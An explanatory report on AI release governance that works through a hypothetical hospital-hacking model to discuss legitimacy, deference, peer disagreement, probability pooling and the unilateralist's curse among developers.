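# How AI developers and overseers should weigh their own safety judgement against legitimate disagreement

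## Being right about a risk and being entitled to decide on it

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, then decide whether to release them, to whom, and with what restrictions. Others often disagree with these decisions. Outside researchers find a danger the company missed, customers find the safeguards too strict, or a government may think the company should never have made the choice alone. A company can use risk analysis to work out only part of its response to such objections. The rest depends on who has the right to decide, which is a question of law and political philosophy.

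In this report, a *developer* is a company that trains and releases AI models. An *overseer* is a body that checks a developer or can overrule it, such as a regulator, a government evaluator, a court or the company's own board. *Stakeholders* are the people and bodies that a decision affects, or that answer for those it affects. A *legitimate disagreement* is an objection from someone with a fair claim to be heard, based on reasons that others could accept as relevant. Overseers, like developers, can be overconfident or dismiss people they should have listened to.

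### One release, three disputes

Suppose a developer has built a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The developer mainly worries that someone will use it to shut down a hospital's network and that patients will die. Its safety team puts the chance of this happening within a year of release at 1%. An outside evaluator, which tests other companies' models, puts it at 20%. The developer plans to release the model but have it refuse most requests about breaking into networks unless the customer has passed an identity check. Security staff at small hospitals object because they want to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems and have neither the paperwork nor the time for the check.

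The gap between 1% and 20% is a disagreement about facts, and the sensible response is to find out where it comes from. The two teams may have used different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how some developers compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. So the 1% might be the extra chance of an attack over what existing models already make possible, and the 20% the total chance of an attack in which the new model plays any part. Both figures could then be right. Alternatively, the evaluator may have worked harder to draw out the model's abilities, or assumed that attackers will get round the safeguards. The teams can check these explanations by exchanging results and rerunning the tests that matter. If a gap remains, they can use existing methods to pool their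 estimates without settling who is in charge.

Even if the developer and the evaluator agreed on the probability of harm, whether to release would still depend on how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values. Let *p* be the chance of the harm, *H* its size and *B* the benefit of release, with *H* and *B* in the same units. Release is worth it when *p* × *H* is less than *B*, which means *p* is below the threshold *t* = *B*/*H*. If *t* is 5%, the developer would release and the evaluator would not, so their factual dispute decides the outcome. If *t* is 0.1%, neither would release, and if it is 30%, both would, so in those two cases their disagreement about the facts doesn't affect the decision.

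Older industries have written risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. The harms are not strictly comparable, but even the developer's 1% would be a hundred times too high by the nuclear standard, so the disagreement with the evaluator would not change whether the risk was acceptable.

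In aviation, regulators set the limit on acceptable risk, not aircraft makers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the level of risk that society is willing to accept. It reports that no AI developer had explicitly set such a level. Developers instead set it implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a way that most outsiders could not interpret. A developer that does this is deciding for society without having been asked to. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), US safety thresholds have mostly come out of broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. It cites Starr, an early writer on acceptable risk, who considered it a mark of an autocratic society to let technical experts decide on risks as well as assess them. That seems too strong, since expert agencies in democracies routinely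 make such decisions, but they do so under a public mandate that a company's safety team lacks.

The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. In the example, *B* goes largely to paying customers and *H* falls on patients, most of whom have never heard of the model. The hospital staff may accept the 1% and still object, because the restrictions leave their own patients less protected. They need a reason to accept this burden or a change in the terms, perhaps a quicker identity check for hospitals, and another test of the model's hacking ability would provide neither. The developer also cannot justify its decision by being confident in its own values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes from the philosopher John Rawls the point that people hold differing but reasonable views about value. Even someone who had found the true morality could probably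 not persuade everyone else of it by evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful technology anyway would mean imposing it on them.

In practice, facts and values are hard to separate. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) discusses an argument that the concept of risk assumes some idea of what is desirable. Somebody had to decide what the 1% estimate would count. It includes deaths from attacks made with the model, but not deaths from attacks that a small hospital could have prevented if it had been allowed to use the model. That choice is a value judgement, even though the figure looks purely factual, so it helps to ask what an estimate leaves out before arguing over its size.

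People who agree about a risk can still disagree about who decides. Suppose everyone puts the chance of an attack at 5% and accepts roughly the same threshold. A regulator may still claim that the law gives it the final say, and a hospital may claim that it alone chooses its staff's tools. More safety evidence will not resolve either claim. The parties have to look for a source of authority in a statute, a contract or a company charter, and if there is none, someone with the power to create one has to do so.

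Developers sometimes argue that they should decide because they know the model best. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, agrees that they know it best but denies that this entitles them to decide, because a developer does not know a business customer's legal duties, contracts or internal approvals, and does not bear the full consequences of what the customer does. Wang would therefore leave developers with strong authority over whether a dangerous capability is released, and give the final say on a particular use to the organisation that authorises it and answers for it. The paper also argues for a particular control system for businesses, and its conclusion fits that system neatly, which is a reason for some caution. Its principle that authority should belong to those who bear the consequences also works less well when the consequences fall on third parties, such as the patients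 in the hospital case. If anything, the principle then supports giving authority to a public body that can act for them.

### Changing an estimate and giving way

*Deference in belief* is changing one's own estimate because someone else holds a different one, whereas *deference in action* is doing what someone else decides while still thinking them mistaken. Philosophers similarly distinguish theoretical from practical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis as its example of theoretical authority, because it gives the patient a reason to believe something. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act.

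A developer can defer in belief without deferring in action, or the reverse. Suppose the developer reads the evaluator's results, finds them careful, and raises its estimate from 1% to 8%. Its threshold is 10%, so it releases the model anyway. It has deferred at least partly in belief, but not in action. Deferring completely in belief would mean simply adopting the evaluator's judgement, which is how one treats what Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls a "guru". Now suppose a regulator orders a three-month hold, which it has the legal power to do. The safety team rechecks its work and still estimates 1%. The developer defers in action but not in belief if it holds the model back and states publicly that it thinks the order is a mistake.

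Doing what you think is wrong because someone else decided it can look irrational. *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (2010) recounts how Richard Wollheim described this puzzle in 1962. A voter believes that policy A ought to be enacted, loses the vote, and accepts policy B because she also believes in the democratic procedure. The puzzle also arises between friends. *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body* (Koltonski 2016) argues that caring properly for a friend sometimes means letting the friend's judgement settle what you should do, even when you disagree with it.

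The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how this can be reasonable. On his view, a legitimate order replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. The developer made its case for 1% before the regulator ruled, so it should not count the 1% again as a reason to release. Other philosophers think an order only adds a strong reason to be weighed against the rest. The difference matters most when a developer is very sure of itself, because enough confidence could outweigh a strong reason but is irrelevant on Raz's view as long as the order stays within its proper scope. Raz's view also has limits. A manager can tell employees what their duties are, but the danger or immorality of a task may fall outside what the manager's order can exclude.

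It is less clear whether anything similar holds for belief. Raz thought people should let expert advice replace their own assessment of the evidence. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, agrees that authority over belief exists, but doubts that reasons for belief can exclude other reasons the way Raz's orders do. In practice, a regulator can order a safety team to delay, but not to believe a 20% estimate. If the team rewrites its own estimate to match the order, the regulator loses information it will want when it reviews the delay.

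### Legitimacy and correctness

A decision is *correct* if it is the right one given the actual risks and benefits. It is *legitimate* if the body that made it was entitled to and did so in an acceptable way, so that even people who think it mistaken have some reason to go along with it. *Procedural legitimacy* is the part of legitimacy that comes from how the body made the decision.

Legitimacy also has a second, descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber. A power is legitimate in this sense when the people under it believe that it is. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies this sense to AI and uses social media as the precedent. The platforms let far more people publish, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should make the rules for speech. Abiri argues that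 appeals panels and written policies can improve how a company uses its power but do not justify its having that power. The descriptive sense is useful for predicting resistance, but it cannot be the whole test, because a developer might be widely trusted while taking risks it has no right to take.

A decision can be legitimate even when it is wrong. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, quotes the philosopher David Estlund's observation that a jury's verdict keeps its authority when the jury has made a mistake. Otherwise jailers would have to act on their own view of each prisoner's guilt. An engineer who releases a model after the board has refused, because they think the board misjudged the risk, is like a jailer who acts on their own view of a prisoner's guilt.

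Estlund requires only that a procedure do better than chance for its mistakes to deserve this respect. Monaghan thinks this is far too little, since a barista who guesses each customer's order by tossing a coin that comes up right 50.01% of the time would meet the standard. Monaghan wants a procedure to be highly reliable, its failures to be unpredictable, and the burden of those failures to fall fairly evenly across the population. These conditions apply to both the regulator and the developer in the hospital case. A regulator whose staff cannot read the test results will fail in predictable ways, and so will a developer that leaves the decision to executives whose bonuses depend on the launch. A legitimate body may get individual decisions wrong, but it loses its claim to be obeyed if it is wrong often enough, or always at the expense of the same people.

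Expertise may give a developer a stronger claim to decide some questions than others. Raz held that the normal way to show that one person has authority over others is to show that the others will act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow that person's directives than if they follow their own judgement. A developer with the best test data might meet this standard on the chance of an attack. It is much harder to see how it could do so on how much danger patients should accept for the benefit of software customers, because its data don't address that question.

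### Who takes part, and in what

The developer usually holds most of the evidence and makes the first decision. Its executives, board and staff may disagree with one another, and they have very unequal power. Under Amazon's safety framework, for instance, the testing team reports any result above the danger threshold to senior leaders, who then decide whether to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon a score of 10% on having designated people who can advise and challenge management about risk.

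Outside evaluators mostly give *advisory* input, which the decision-maker may set aside, while a court or regulator can give *binding* input, which the decision-maker must follow. Governments are hard to classify because the same state may regulate a model, test it and buy it. Its authority as a regulator does not automatically make its wishes as a customer binding. Business customers build products on the model, individual users work with it directly, and the wider public includes people who never use it. Standards bodies take this last group into account. Ziosi and colleagues cite one standard that lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among those affected by self-driving cars.

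Most disputes concern one of five decisions. A developer can *release* a model, either to everyone at once or in stages. It can *withhold* a finished model, or *restrict* who may use it and for what. It can *withdraw* a model already on the market, and it can *pause* training or a planned launch. Developers also use their newest models internally before any release, and Ziosi and colleagues note that much less is known about how they make that decision. The choices differ in *reversibility*, meaning how fully and how easily someone can undo their effects. A company can lift a pause within a day but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

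### Two ways to fail

A decision-maker can go wrong by overriding people it should have listened to. The developer might dismiss the 20% as alarmism, release the model, and learn from an attack that the evaluator had tested more thoroughly. It might also ignore the regulator's hold and turn out to be right about the 1%. No harm follows, but the developer has still made a decision that belonged to someone else and set a precedent for the next developer, who may be wrong.

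The opposite failure is to abandon a sound judgement under pressure. Suppose newspapers report the hospitals' complaint and the developer drops the identity check to stop the bad publicity. The developer tested the product and estimated the risk at 1% with the check in place, and nobody has estimated what it is without the check. Overseers can fail in the same way, for example when a regulator approves a model because a minister wants it launched.

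It is more useful to examine what each objection contains than to always stand firm or always give way. Always standing firm guards against the second failure but makes the first more likely, and always giving way does the reverse. An objection may contain evidence about the harm, an account of burdens the decision-maker had left out, or a claim to the right to decide. The hospitals' letters are good evidence of the burden the identity check puts on them, but not of how likely an attack is. The developer should act on the evidence about the burden if it can do so safely.

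## How far disagreement should move a safety estimate

In the hospital example, the developer puts the chance of a deadly attack at 1% and the evaluator puts it at 20%. Suppose the two teams still disagree after exchanging results, agreeing on a baseline and rerunning the tests. Each now knows that another competent team has studied the same evidence and reached a very different estimate. Philosophers have argued for two decades about how much that knowledge alone should change someone's mind. They usually start with *epistemic peers*, two people who are equally well placed to get a particular question right.

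### Meeting in the middle

Elga defends the *equal weight view*, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. He imagines two friends, equally good at judging finishes, who watch a close horse race and are each sure that a different horse won. Suppose each could reasonably still be 70% confident after learning that the other disagrees. Over many such races, each could count up the disagreements and conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes, without ever finding out which horses had won. Elga thinks this is absurd. A safety team does much the same if it counts every disagreement with an outside evaluator as another mistake by the evaluator.

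Elga thinks some people's opinions deserve more weight than others. His general rule is that after a disagreement, you should be as confident that you're right as you would have expected to be beforehand. That earlier estimate should take into account what you know about the circumstances, but not your reasoning on the disputed question. If you already expected your friend to be the mistaken one in 80% of disagreements on very hot days, you can be 80% confident when you disagree on such a day.

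Christensen (2007) reaches a similar position in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should treat the two answers as about equally likely. But if the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could dismiss the answer, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. Christensen argues that the grounds for dismissing someone's answer should be independent of the reasoning in dispute. The developer may therefore reject the evaluator's 20% estimate if it finds that the evaluator counted the same attack twice, but not merely because its own analysis gave 1%.

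A safety team that is usually right still needs to know how often it is right when a good evaluator disagrees with it, because that rate can be much lower than its overall record. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) gives an example of two copy-editors counting the mistakes in articles. They agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree in the remaining 10%, when each is right half the time. Each editor is right 85% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when they disagree.

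If the developer replies that both estimates are reasonable and each team can keep its own, it will have difficulty justifying the release of a model that could endanger patients. Christensen tests this idea with two doctors who have the same patient and evidence. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is only 35% confident. The first doctor can hardly prescribe the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's figure just as well.

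### What the evidence itself supports

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view, on which peers split the difference, ignores the evidence they were arguing about. Suppose one peer is 80% confident of a hypothesis, the other is 20% confident, and the evidence supports 20%. Under this view, both move to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. Both peers can also misread the evidence. If it supports 30% but they start at 70% and 90%, they will settle on 80%, which is reasonable under the equal weight view.

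Kelly's earlier paper, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), defended a more *steadfast* view, on which someone who has read the evidence correctly may keep their opinion when others disagree. He later decided that this went too far. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues, each of whom independently judges it unsound. The colleagues are wrong, but the mathematician should still become less sure, because their verdicts are evidence of a possible mistake. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, a reasonable estimate depends on both the original evidence and peers' judgements of it. One dissenter may count for little against a strong proof, but a large number of independent dissenters can outweigh almost any other evidence.

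Kelly seems right that the original evidence should still count. But a team that has misread its test results can feel as sure as one that has read them well, and his view includes no formula for telling them apart. The developer can apply his view by giving a third team the full test records as well as the two percentages. If that team finds a flaw in one of the analyses, the developer should not average the flawed number with the sound one, because averaging is for disagreement that remains when nobody can find the error.

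### Whether the advice defeats itself

Many able philosophers reject *conciliationism*, the view that people should move towards the opinions of peers who disagree with them. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes the equal weight view, a form of conciliationism, must therefore become less confident in that view.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, imagines that Connie is 99% sure of conciliationism and that Steadman, whom she regards as her equal, is just as sure of the steadfast view. After they talk, Connie drops to about 50%. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 99%, so she compromises at about 75%. That makes her mostly a conciliationist again, which brings her down to about 62%, and the adjustments continue. The philosopher Matt Weiner found a point where they can stop.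 If Connie starts out certain, her final confidence *c* must satisfy *c* = 0.5*c* + (1 − *c*), which gives two-thirds. Christensen still finds the reasoning odd, because the more Connie trusts conciliationism, the more reason she has to doubt it.

In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) solves the problem by saying people should conciliate about everything except disagreement itself. He compares this to a consumer magazine that always ranks itself first among consumer magazines. It does so for consistency rather than out of favouritism, since recommending a rival would mean telling readers to follow the rival's contrary advice on toasters. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that the exception is still arbitrary. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, thinks conciliationism can probably never escape the problem, because peers will also dispute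 the premises of any defence. Justin replies that this needn't be fatal if belief comes in degrees. Someone who is 90% confident in conciliationism and meets a peer at 50% would average to 70% and still favour it. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16am that he suspects he is slightly more confident of conciliationism than he should be by its own standard.

The puzzle has limited importance for the developer because it arises when people disagree about the rule for handling disagreement, while the two teams disagree about attacks on hospitals. The teams can adopt a rule for combining their estimates without being certain that it is the best one.

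### Modesty and its critics

People interested in AI and other catastrophic risks had a related argument in 2017. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued that you should give your own conviction no more weight than one other peer's, and much less than an expert's. He compared an amateur's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock. People often reject experts as biased, but Lewis said those people must also show that they are less biased themselves, or have another advantage that makes up for knowing less.

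Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, took the other side in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when people should think they can do something unusually well. His answer depends heavily on incentives. He had judged the Bank of Japan's monetary policy to be much too tight, and he argued that the bank's expertise was a poor reason to think he was wrong. Its officials faced no penalty for being wrong, and outsiders had no way to profit by correcting them. Yudkowsky accepts that a lasting disagreement can show somebody has made a mistake. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. But Yudkowsky doesn't think real people fix their mistakes by copying the compromise that ideal reasoners would reach.

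Lewis replied that stories of vindicated mavericks leave out the more numerous mavericks who were wrong. Even the best contrarians he knew of, though right more often than chance, were wrong more often than not. That is a fair warning to a developer who overrules a broad expert consensus. But the developer should also worry about Yudkowsky's point about incentives, because patients would bear most of the harm if its 1% estimate were too low.

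It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. In the hospital case, the developer could consult specialists in AI testing, people who investigate network attacks, or hospital engineers who know which machines fail when a network goes down. Each group knows about a different step between the model and a patient's death, so the developer would do better to ask each about its own step than to average their guesses about the whole.

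The most practical idea in Lewis's essay is that a developer should keep two safety estimates, one based only on its own judgement and one that also takes account of everyone else's. It should publish the first, because other people need its independent judgement, and base its decisions on the second. If every developer acted only on its own judgement, the most optimistic developer would release first. This is an instance of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone.

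### Two ways to combine 1% and 20%

The simplest method is *linear pooling*, a weighted average of the probabilities. If *p*₁ is the developer's estimate, *p*₂ is the evaluator's and *w* is the developer's weight, the pooled estimate *P* is:

*P* = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂

The other common method averages *log-odds*. It turns each probability into odds, takes the logarithm, averages, and then converts back:

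ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *w* × ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + (1 − *w*) × ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂))

A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, with a logarithm of about −4.60. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, with a logarithm of about −1.39. The midpoint of the two logarithms is about −2.99, which converts back to a probability of about 4.8%. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the pooled estimate is below a threshold of 3%.

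| Weights (developer/evaluator) | Linear pooling | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 10.5%: withhold | 4.8%: withhold |
| 70/30 | 6.7%: withhold | 2.6%: release |

The decision changes from one cell to the next even though nobody's evidence does. With log-odds pooling, the developer can release the model once the weight on its own estimate passes about 65%, while linear pooling requires a weight of more than 89%. Between those two weights, whether the model is released depends on the formula.

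The choice between linear pooling and averaging log-odds should depend on the kind of disagreement. Suppose the teams have incompatible theories about how attackers behave, and an observer thinks each theory is equally likely to be right. The observer's probability of an attack is then half of 1% plus half of 20%, so linear pooling is exactly right. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both teams are making noisy measurements of the same thing and tend to be off by a factor of, say, three.

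Pooling log-odds also handles new evidence more consistently. If both teams agree that a new test triples the odds of an attack, their pooled estimate rises to 13.1% whether they pool before or after updating. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 26.0% if they pool first and 22.9% if they update first.

However, averaging log-odds gives a lot of power to anyone who claims to be nearly certain. If the developer lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the equal-weight linear pool falls only from 10.5% to 10.0%, but the log-odds pool falls from 4.8% to 0.5%, well under the threshold. A developer that wants to release could therefore get under the threshold by being overconfident. Where one side has a stake in a low answer, linear pooling is the safer default, although it gives similar power to an evaluator who exaggerates a danger. Whichever rule the teams use, they should pick it before they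 see each other's estimates.

Simple averaging can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%, a problem Justin reports from work by the philosophers Jehle and Fitelson. Suppose the developer puts the probability of a deadly attack at 1%, a harmless one at 4%, a failed attempt at 15% and no attempt at 80%. If it averages only the first figure with the evaluator's 20% and leaves the rest alone, the total is 109.5%. It has to adjust the other figures as well, and Jehle and Fitelson suggest changing them as little as possible.

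### What should change the weights

The best reason to favour one team is a better track record. Forecasters often measure this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For rare disasters, though, a useful score takes a long time to build up. Suppose the two teams start with equal weights and have given the same 1% and 20% for a series of comparable releases. A year without an attack has a 99% chance on the developer's figure and an 80% chance on the evaluator's, so one such year should raise the developer's weight to about 55%. It should reach 70% only after four such releases. A single attack would then bring it down to about 10%, because the evaluator's figure made the attack twenty times as likely.

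*Private evidence* can also justify giving one's own judgement more weight. Elga describes someone who has secretly seeded the clouds for rain and hears a forecaster give a 5% chance of rain. However good the forecaster is, she doesn't know about the seeding, so the sensible estimate is the one she would give if she did. Elga writes this as *P′*(*H*|*X*), her probability for the outcome *H* given the extra information *X*. Likewise, a developer with unpublished test results should ask what the evaluator would say after reading them. Lewis warns that people overrate their private evidence, which experts may already know about or consider weak. The developer can check by showing experts the results and seeing how much their estimates change. If it can't publish the results for security reasons, it can let a few evaluators read them in confidence. If it shows them to nobody, outsiders have little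 reason to give its judgement extra weight because of them.

People should also check whether estimates share sources. Lewis points out that if independent guesses scatter randomly around the truth, the average of ten has about a third of the error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. Much of this benefit disappears when the guesses rely on the same information. If the errors of *n* estimates have an average correlation of *r*, the estimates are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth fewer than two. In the hospital case, suppose three research groups read the evaluator's report and also announce 20%. A simple average of all five estimates would be 16.2%. But if the three groups did no tests of their own, they have only repeated the evaluator's opinion, and the average should stay at 10.5%. Likewise,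 a developer should not count endorsements from experts who have seen only its own summary as independent estimates.

People can double count an opinion without meaning to. In one of Lewis's examples, Adam is 80% confident of something, and Beatrice and Charlie are each 40% confident. The average is about 53%. If Beatrice first moves to 60% out of respect for Adam and reports that, the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. This is another reason for teams to report what they thought before hearing from anyone else.

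A financial interest calls for a different kind of correction. Christensen gives the example of a parent who is sure their child is the best violinist in the school. Anyone can discount the parent's opinion without judging the child's playing, because parents tend to overrate their children. Similarly, an overseer can discount a developer's low risk estimate if developers tend to underestimate risks when a launch depends on the result. Evaluators have interests too, since an alarming finding can bring them publicity or funding.

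If there is any evidence of how far off an interested party's estimates usually are, the overseer should correct the estimate before pooling it. Lowering the party's weight instead is cruder, because it treats the error as random when it probably runs in one direction. For example, if past developers' odds of an attack had turned out to be a third of what they should have been, the overseer would triple this developer's odds, raising the probability from 1% to about 2.9%, and then pool it with the 20%. With equal weights, the result is 11.5% by linear pooling and 8.0% by log-odds pooling. The overseer will rarely know the size of the bias, so it might try several plausible corrections and see whether any of them changes the decision.

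### Facts, but not thresholds

All these methods assume that the two teams are trying to estimate the same thing. Averaging helps because one team's errors can cancel out the other's. These methods suit estimates of the chance of an attack, because an attack will either happen or not, and people can compare the teams' accuracy over many such forecasts.

Averaging risk thresholds is different from averaging probability estimates. Suppose the developer would accept a 5% chance of the harm in return for the model's benefits, and patients would accept only 0.1%. The linear average is 2.55%, but it doesn't correct an error, because the patients have not misread the evidence. Lewis makes a similar exception for tastes. If Adam works best to Bach and Beatrice to Beethoven, neither would do better by listening to half of each. But unlike Adam and Beatrice, the developer and patients have to live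 with the same decision, so they may still need to compromise. They should then bargain or vote openly, rather than hide the compromise inside a probability.

Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers, in which case one person might be a better judge of them than another. But nobody can check a person's moral track record the way they can check a forecaster's predictions of rain. Many disputes involve both factual and moral questions. In the disagreement over how serious a bypass of Anthropic's Fable 5 model was, for instance, the parties should pool their estimates of what the bypass let people do, which is a factual question, and argue separately about how much of that is tolerable.

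### How people actually use advice

People tend to give too little weight to other people's estimates. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. The weight a person gave the advice was how far they moved divided by the distance between the two estimates. Someone who first says 1800, sees 1850 and settles on 1815 gives the advice a weight of 15/50, or 30%, which was roughly the average. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

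The 70/30 split in the table is therefore about what we would expect from a developer with no special reason to trust itself. With log-odds and a 3% threshold, this ordinary favouritism towards its own judgement is enough to change the decision from withholding the model to releasing it.

In *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people often keep their own answer entirely, and at other times take the average or switch to the other person's answer. An average weight of 30% on advice therefore doesn't mean that everyone moves about a third of the way towards it. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

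Averaging works well because two estimates often fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the real chance of an attack were 10%, the developer's estimate of 1% would be 9 points too low and the evaluator's 20% would be 10 points too high, but their average would be off by only half a point. If the real chance were 30%, both estimates would be too low, and their average would miss by 19.5 points, which is the average of the two teams' errors. Choosing one estimate can be more accurate than averaging, but only if the teams differ a lot in accuracy and the person choosing can tell which is better. Soll and Larrick found that people choose more often than those conditions justify.

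These experiments used questions with known answers and fairly low stakes, so the results may not fully apply to a company deciding whether to launch a product. But a company is probably at least as attached to its own estimate as a volunteer guessing historical dates. As a simple precaution, someone outside the safety team could pool the estimates.

### When forecasters talk and still disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could close a much larger gap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people worried about AI, mostly specialists in AI risk, and 11 sceptics, mostly *superforecasters* (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Over eight weeks in 2023, they exchanged arguments and looked for near-future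 events that would change their minds.

At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Misunderstanding alone did not explain the gap. The participants identified some informative questions about near-term events, but none whose answers would settle much of the dispute. The two groups were closer on a broader set of very bad outcomes within 1,000 years, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from different general expectations about how fast the world changes and how well people respond to danger.

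Elga's work helps explain why so much discussion changed so little. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and most related questions. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about all of those, she doesn't regard her as a peer on abortion, however intelligent and well informed Beth is. Disagreements about AI catastrophe also involve many related beliefs. Someone who expects very rapid progress will think that a person who expects slow progress is starting from a wrong assumption, and vice versa. Under Elga's equal weight view, neither then has to move halfway toward the other's estimate. This may accurately describe how each side reasons, but it would also let a developer dismiss every critic who holds a different general view of AI.

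An overseer who belongs to neither camp still has to decide how to use the two estimates. With equal weights, linear pooling gives about 10% and averaging log-odds gives about 1.7%, so the choice of formula alone changes the answer almost sixfold. Reporting only the pooled figure would be misleading here. The overseer should report both camps' estimates and ask whether the proposed precautions would be worthwhile under each. The hospital dispute is easier because it concerns a single year and a fairly specific kind of attack, and the teams can test many of the steps they disagree on.

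People can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Suppose the two camps' median dates for AI outperforming most professionals were only three years apart. That would be a small gap for such a distant forecast, but the forecast would cover only when the capability will arrive, not what people will do with it. Members of each camp could also disagree widely with one another even if the two medians were close.

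Competent people also disagree about smaller technical questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated that humans would match them 77% of the time. By that estimate, a capable reviewer will disagree with the experts in nearly one case in four, so a single dissenting reviewer is only modest evidence that a safety team has chosen badly. Three dissenting reviewers are much stronger evidence if their errors are independent. If each disagreed with the experts one time in four, all three would reject a choice that matched the experts' only about once in 64 cases. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if all three had read the same critical memo beforehand.

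## When one company's judgement is enough to release or withhold a model

A pooled safety estimate is of little use if one developer can ignore it and release a dangerous model anyway. Suppose five developers have each built a model as good at breaking into networks as the one in the hospital example, and releasing any of the five would do more harm than good. Four see this and withhold their models. The fifth misreads its test results and releases its model, so hospitals face the danger the other four tried to prevent.

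*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is likely to happen even if every developer means well. Every developer's estimate contains some error, and the release goes ahead if the most optimistic one favours it, even if all the others object. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and only one had to think it was a good idea. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

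### Five developers and one harmful release

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a release has a true value to society, *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*. Each of *N* developers estimates it, with a random error that is independent of the others' errors. A developer wrongly favours a harmful release when its error is large enough to lift a negative value above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance of this mistake is:

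*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

The chance that at least one developer makes the mistake is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each of five developers has a 10% chance (*p*) of misjudging a harmful release, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the release happens 41% of the time. These figures are for developers who are neither selfish nor biased. If commercial pressure raised *p* to 20%, the chance of a harmful release would rise to 67%.

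If the developers vote and accept the result, a harmful release goes ahead only when at least three of the five make the same mistake, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

Giving every developer a veto would make harmful releases less likely, but it would also block more beneficial ones. Suppose a release would do more good than harm, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful. If any one of them can block it, there is a 41% chance that it will be blocked. Under a majority vote, the chance is only 0.9%. Bostrom and colleagues compare the veto arrangement to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

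Rules between a simple majority and a veto are also possible. If four of the five had to approve, the vote would allow a harmful release about 0.05% of the time and block a beneficial one about 8% of the time. That rule is sensible if a harmful release would be far worse than losing a beneficial one, as it might be for a model that can shut down hospitals.

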